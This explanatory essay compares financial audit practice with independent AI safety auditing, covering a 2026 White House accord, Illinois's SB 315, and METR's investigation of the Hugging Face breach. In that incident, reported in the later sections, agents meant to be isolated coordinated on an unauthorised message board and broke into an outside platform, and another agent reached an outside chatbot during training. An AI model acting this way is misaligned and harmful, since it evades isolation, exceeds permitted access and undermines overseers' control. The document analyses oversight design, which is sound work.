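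An audit is no use if nobody fixes the problems it finds. In 1994 internal auditors at Barings, a British bank, recommended that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, no longer keep the records of his own trades. Managers let him continue, and the losses he hid bankrupted the bank in February 1995.

Layers can also make people careless. A British parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security, because they blurred responsibility and the people checking traders lacked the status to challenge them. Like the safeguards in the audit risk model, layers help most when they fail for different reasons, since three layers that rely on the same incomplete log may all miss the same fault.

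### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Alex Karp of Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Kanchwala (2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

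*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each of the accord's four layers. The examples in the last column of the table are invented.

| In the accord | In finance | What it might catch at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks | Managers' controls, and the risk and compliance specialists who watch them | An agent in training tries to reach the internet |
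| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems found | Internal audit | The alarm went off, but nobody read it for nine hours |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | The outside auditor | Staff had blocked only the escape routes they had thought of |
| An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed | The audit committee | Managers put off a repair for three months to meet a release date |

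Under the accord, the engineers who run a control and the specialists who monitor it form a single layer. A developer could therefore comply without a separate risk department, as long as another team checked the controls.

A bigger difference is that investors can read the audit opinion on a listed company's accounts, whereas under the accord the outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Customers and the public may never learn what the auditor found. The committee may also be less independent than its name suggests. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

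News reports also differ on what the auditor will examine. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the auditors as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Mascellino describes the narrower job of assessing whether the company's controls work. Those controls could all work while a model does something dangerous that none of them covers.

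### A start or a substitute?

The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the industry would police itself. Kanchwala found the document "thin on details". Neither Kanchwala nor Mascellino describes any penalty for breaking the accord or any deadline for the companies to put the layers in place. The accord has no rules on who may act as the outside auditor.

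Six competing developers have publicly accepted that people other than their own staff should also check their safety controls. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", though one that leaves other questions unanswered. Voluntary outside checks have a precedent in finance, where many American companies hired outside auditors before Congress made audits compulsory for listed companies in the 1930s.

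The signatories and the White House disagree about what should follow the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. Trump has also talked of setting up a ten-person board to police AI safety, though it is unclear whether its decisions would have any force.

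Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI assurance, makes the most detailed criticism. She objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor could spend a few weeks on the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels or several years on the third, and either would apparently satisfy the accord. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living*, a commentary by another auditor on Federal News Network (2026), adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

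Established audit firms would gain from such rules because they already have the accreditations and could comply more easily than a new research group. But Desai's main objection doesn't depend on her motives. The accord apparently allows a firm to help design a developer's controls and later approve them as the outside auditor.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois answered some of these objections in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit. The law firm Cooley describes this as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*,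 2026).

The audit rule covers "large frontier developers", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines by computing power and revenue. The company must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take nearly four months to reach that total. The company and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The maker of the screening tool would fall far below both limits, though the supplier of the language model inside the tool might not.

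The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. The definition excludes other large-scale harms, such as a hiring tool turning away thousands of qualified people.

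From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework sets out how the company decides when a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The outside audit becomes compulsory on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

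The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and Illinois, unlike California, has no register of auditors. The law does not expressly forbid auditors to audit a framework they helped write, though the auditing standards may rule this out. Auditors must disclose conflicts of interest in their reports.

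The auditor is entitled to all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can make her read them on its premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes. She must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures from the rules, and explain her methods and the kinds of information she reviewed. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. In the accord's terms, her work therefore covers the company's controls and the internal team that checks them. The law does not require a board committee, but the company must pass on employees' anonymous safety warnings to its directors at least every three months.

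Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

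Only the Attorney General can sue over violations. The penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Since every company covered has revenue above $500 million, a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A bad audit report might cost a developer more in lost customers. Developers must share the cost of administering the Illinois law, so the state has avoided the problem of New York City's regulator, which received no new money to enforce the city's law on hiring tools.

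### Compliance and adequacy

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complies with the law and with its own framework, but does not have to judge whether following the framework would make the company's models safe enough.

Someone who reads only the auditors' conclusions about two developers could trust the wrong one. Suppose both developers test whether their models can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The first promises to hold back any model that completes more than 10% of the test tasks, and the second sets its limit at 60%. The first tests 11 of its 12 models but forgets the last, so its auditor reports a material deviation. The second tests every model, releases one that completes 55% of the tasks, and gets a clean report.

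The penalties make this worse because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises less is less likely to be fined. The law partly limits this by requiring every framework to cover the same ten topics. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore compare the two limits if the companies publish them precisely enough.

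Financial auditors rarely face this problem, because outside bodies set the accounting standards. An auditor can find that a company's accounts break those standards even if they follow the company's own policy. Most large American companies also measure their financial controls against a framework from COSO, a committee sponsored by several accounting associations.

Auditors still have reasons to start with compliance. A strict framework is useless if managers ignore it, and an auditor can find out from records whether they do. To judge whether the framework is adequate, she would have to decide how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should accept, and she has no public mandate to do that. A safety case of the kind OpenAI has proposed would at least give her the company's argument that its measures are enough, which she could try to refute. But someone with public authority would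 still have to set the acceptable level of risk.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best recent example of outside assessment is the investigation of a security breach in July 2026. About 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the breach and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

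OpenAI gave the investigators six days on its premises, which allowed them to go beyond the company's own account, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They established that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board and achieved things that none of them could have done alone, which testing one agent at a time would have missed.

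If all three people were there for eight hours on each of the six days, they had 144 working hours, or about 12 minutes for each of the 700 agents. They could not have read everything closely, so they must have relied on samples, searches or software to find the important parts.

The investigators also studied the agents' reasoning, but outsiders can only infer a model's motives from what it did and wrote. What it writes may not reveal everything that influenced it. An inquiry into one break-in also cannot establish how many others went unnoticed, or whether the company's remaining controls work. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot during training did so less than four weeks after METR published.

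The investigation examined the agents but did not audit the people in charge of them. Basu relates a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the failure was like the one at Barings, where staff had found the weakness and managers did not act. An internal audit team that can report directly to the board would be better placed to deal with this than an outsider who arrives after the damage.

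An investigation like METR's also depends on the company giving investigators access. The Illinois General Assembly's law might not have required OpenAI even to report the break-in. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether these agents did that.

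### Where the financial model breaks down

Few people can do this work. An accounting firm knows how to gather evidence and manage conflicts of interest, but may have nobody who can judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Research groups like METR understand the models but may never have carried out an audit under formal standards. As Desai puts it, neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. The two kinds of organisation could work together, but many of the best-qualified experts work for the developers or used to, and some may still own shares in a company they would be auditing. The Illinois ban on financial interests applies to the audit firm and the developer, but for individual auditors the law only requires the report to disclose their conflicts.

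Auditors also lack an agreed measure of catastrophic risk. A financial auditor can compare a $2 million error with a company's $1 billion profit and decide that it is too small to matter. Illinois defines how large a catastrophe has to be, but not how likely it has to be before a developer must act. Anthropic describes its own estimate of the risk as "low". Even if a developer gave a number, such as 1 in 1,000 a year, an auditor couldn't check it against experience, because centuries would probably pass without a catastrophe even if the number were correct. Without a scale, the auditor also can't easily decide which departures are "material". A skipped test might be a clerical slip, or it might be the only test that would have revealed a dangerous ability.

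Annual audits suit accounts better than AI models. If an audit covers all of 2028 and the developer publishes the report in April 2029, a model released in January 2028 will have been in use for 15 months, and customers may already have replaced it. Illinois partly fills this gap by requiring developers to publish risk summaries whenever they release a new or substantially changed model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers write all of these summaries themselves. Auditors of listed American companies also carry out a lighter review of the accounts each quarter, and AI auditors could do something similar whenever a developer trains a much more capable model.

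Even a quarterly review may come too late. When an auditor finds an error in last year's accounts, the company can correct them and investors may recover some of their losses in court, but a biological attack cannot be undone. The most important checks therefore have to happen before release, and sometimes before or during training.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) would add government as a further layer. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, wants developers to evaluate their own models rigorously, qualified third parties to assess them independently, and governments to test the most advanced ones before release. The law would require the government tests. Governments have sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor may never see, and they could set the safety standards that developers now write for themselves. Microsoft builds its own models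 and sells access to other companies' models, so it has a commercial interest in which models count as advanced enough for compulsory testing. Governments would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as auditors and developers.
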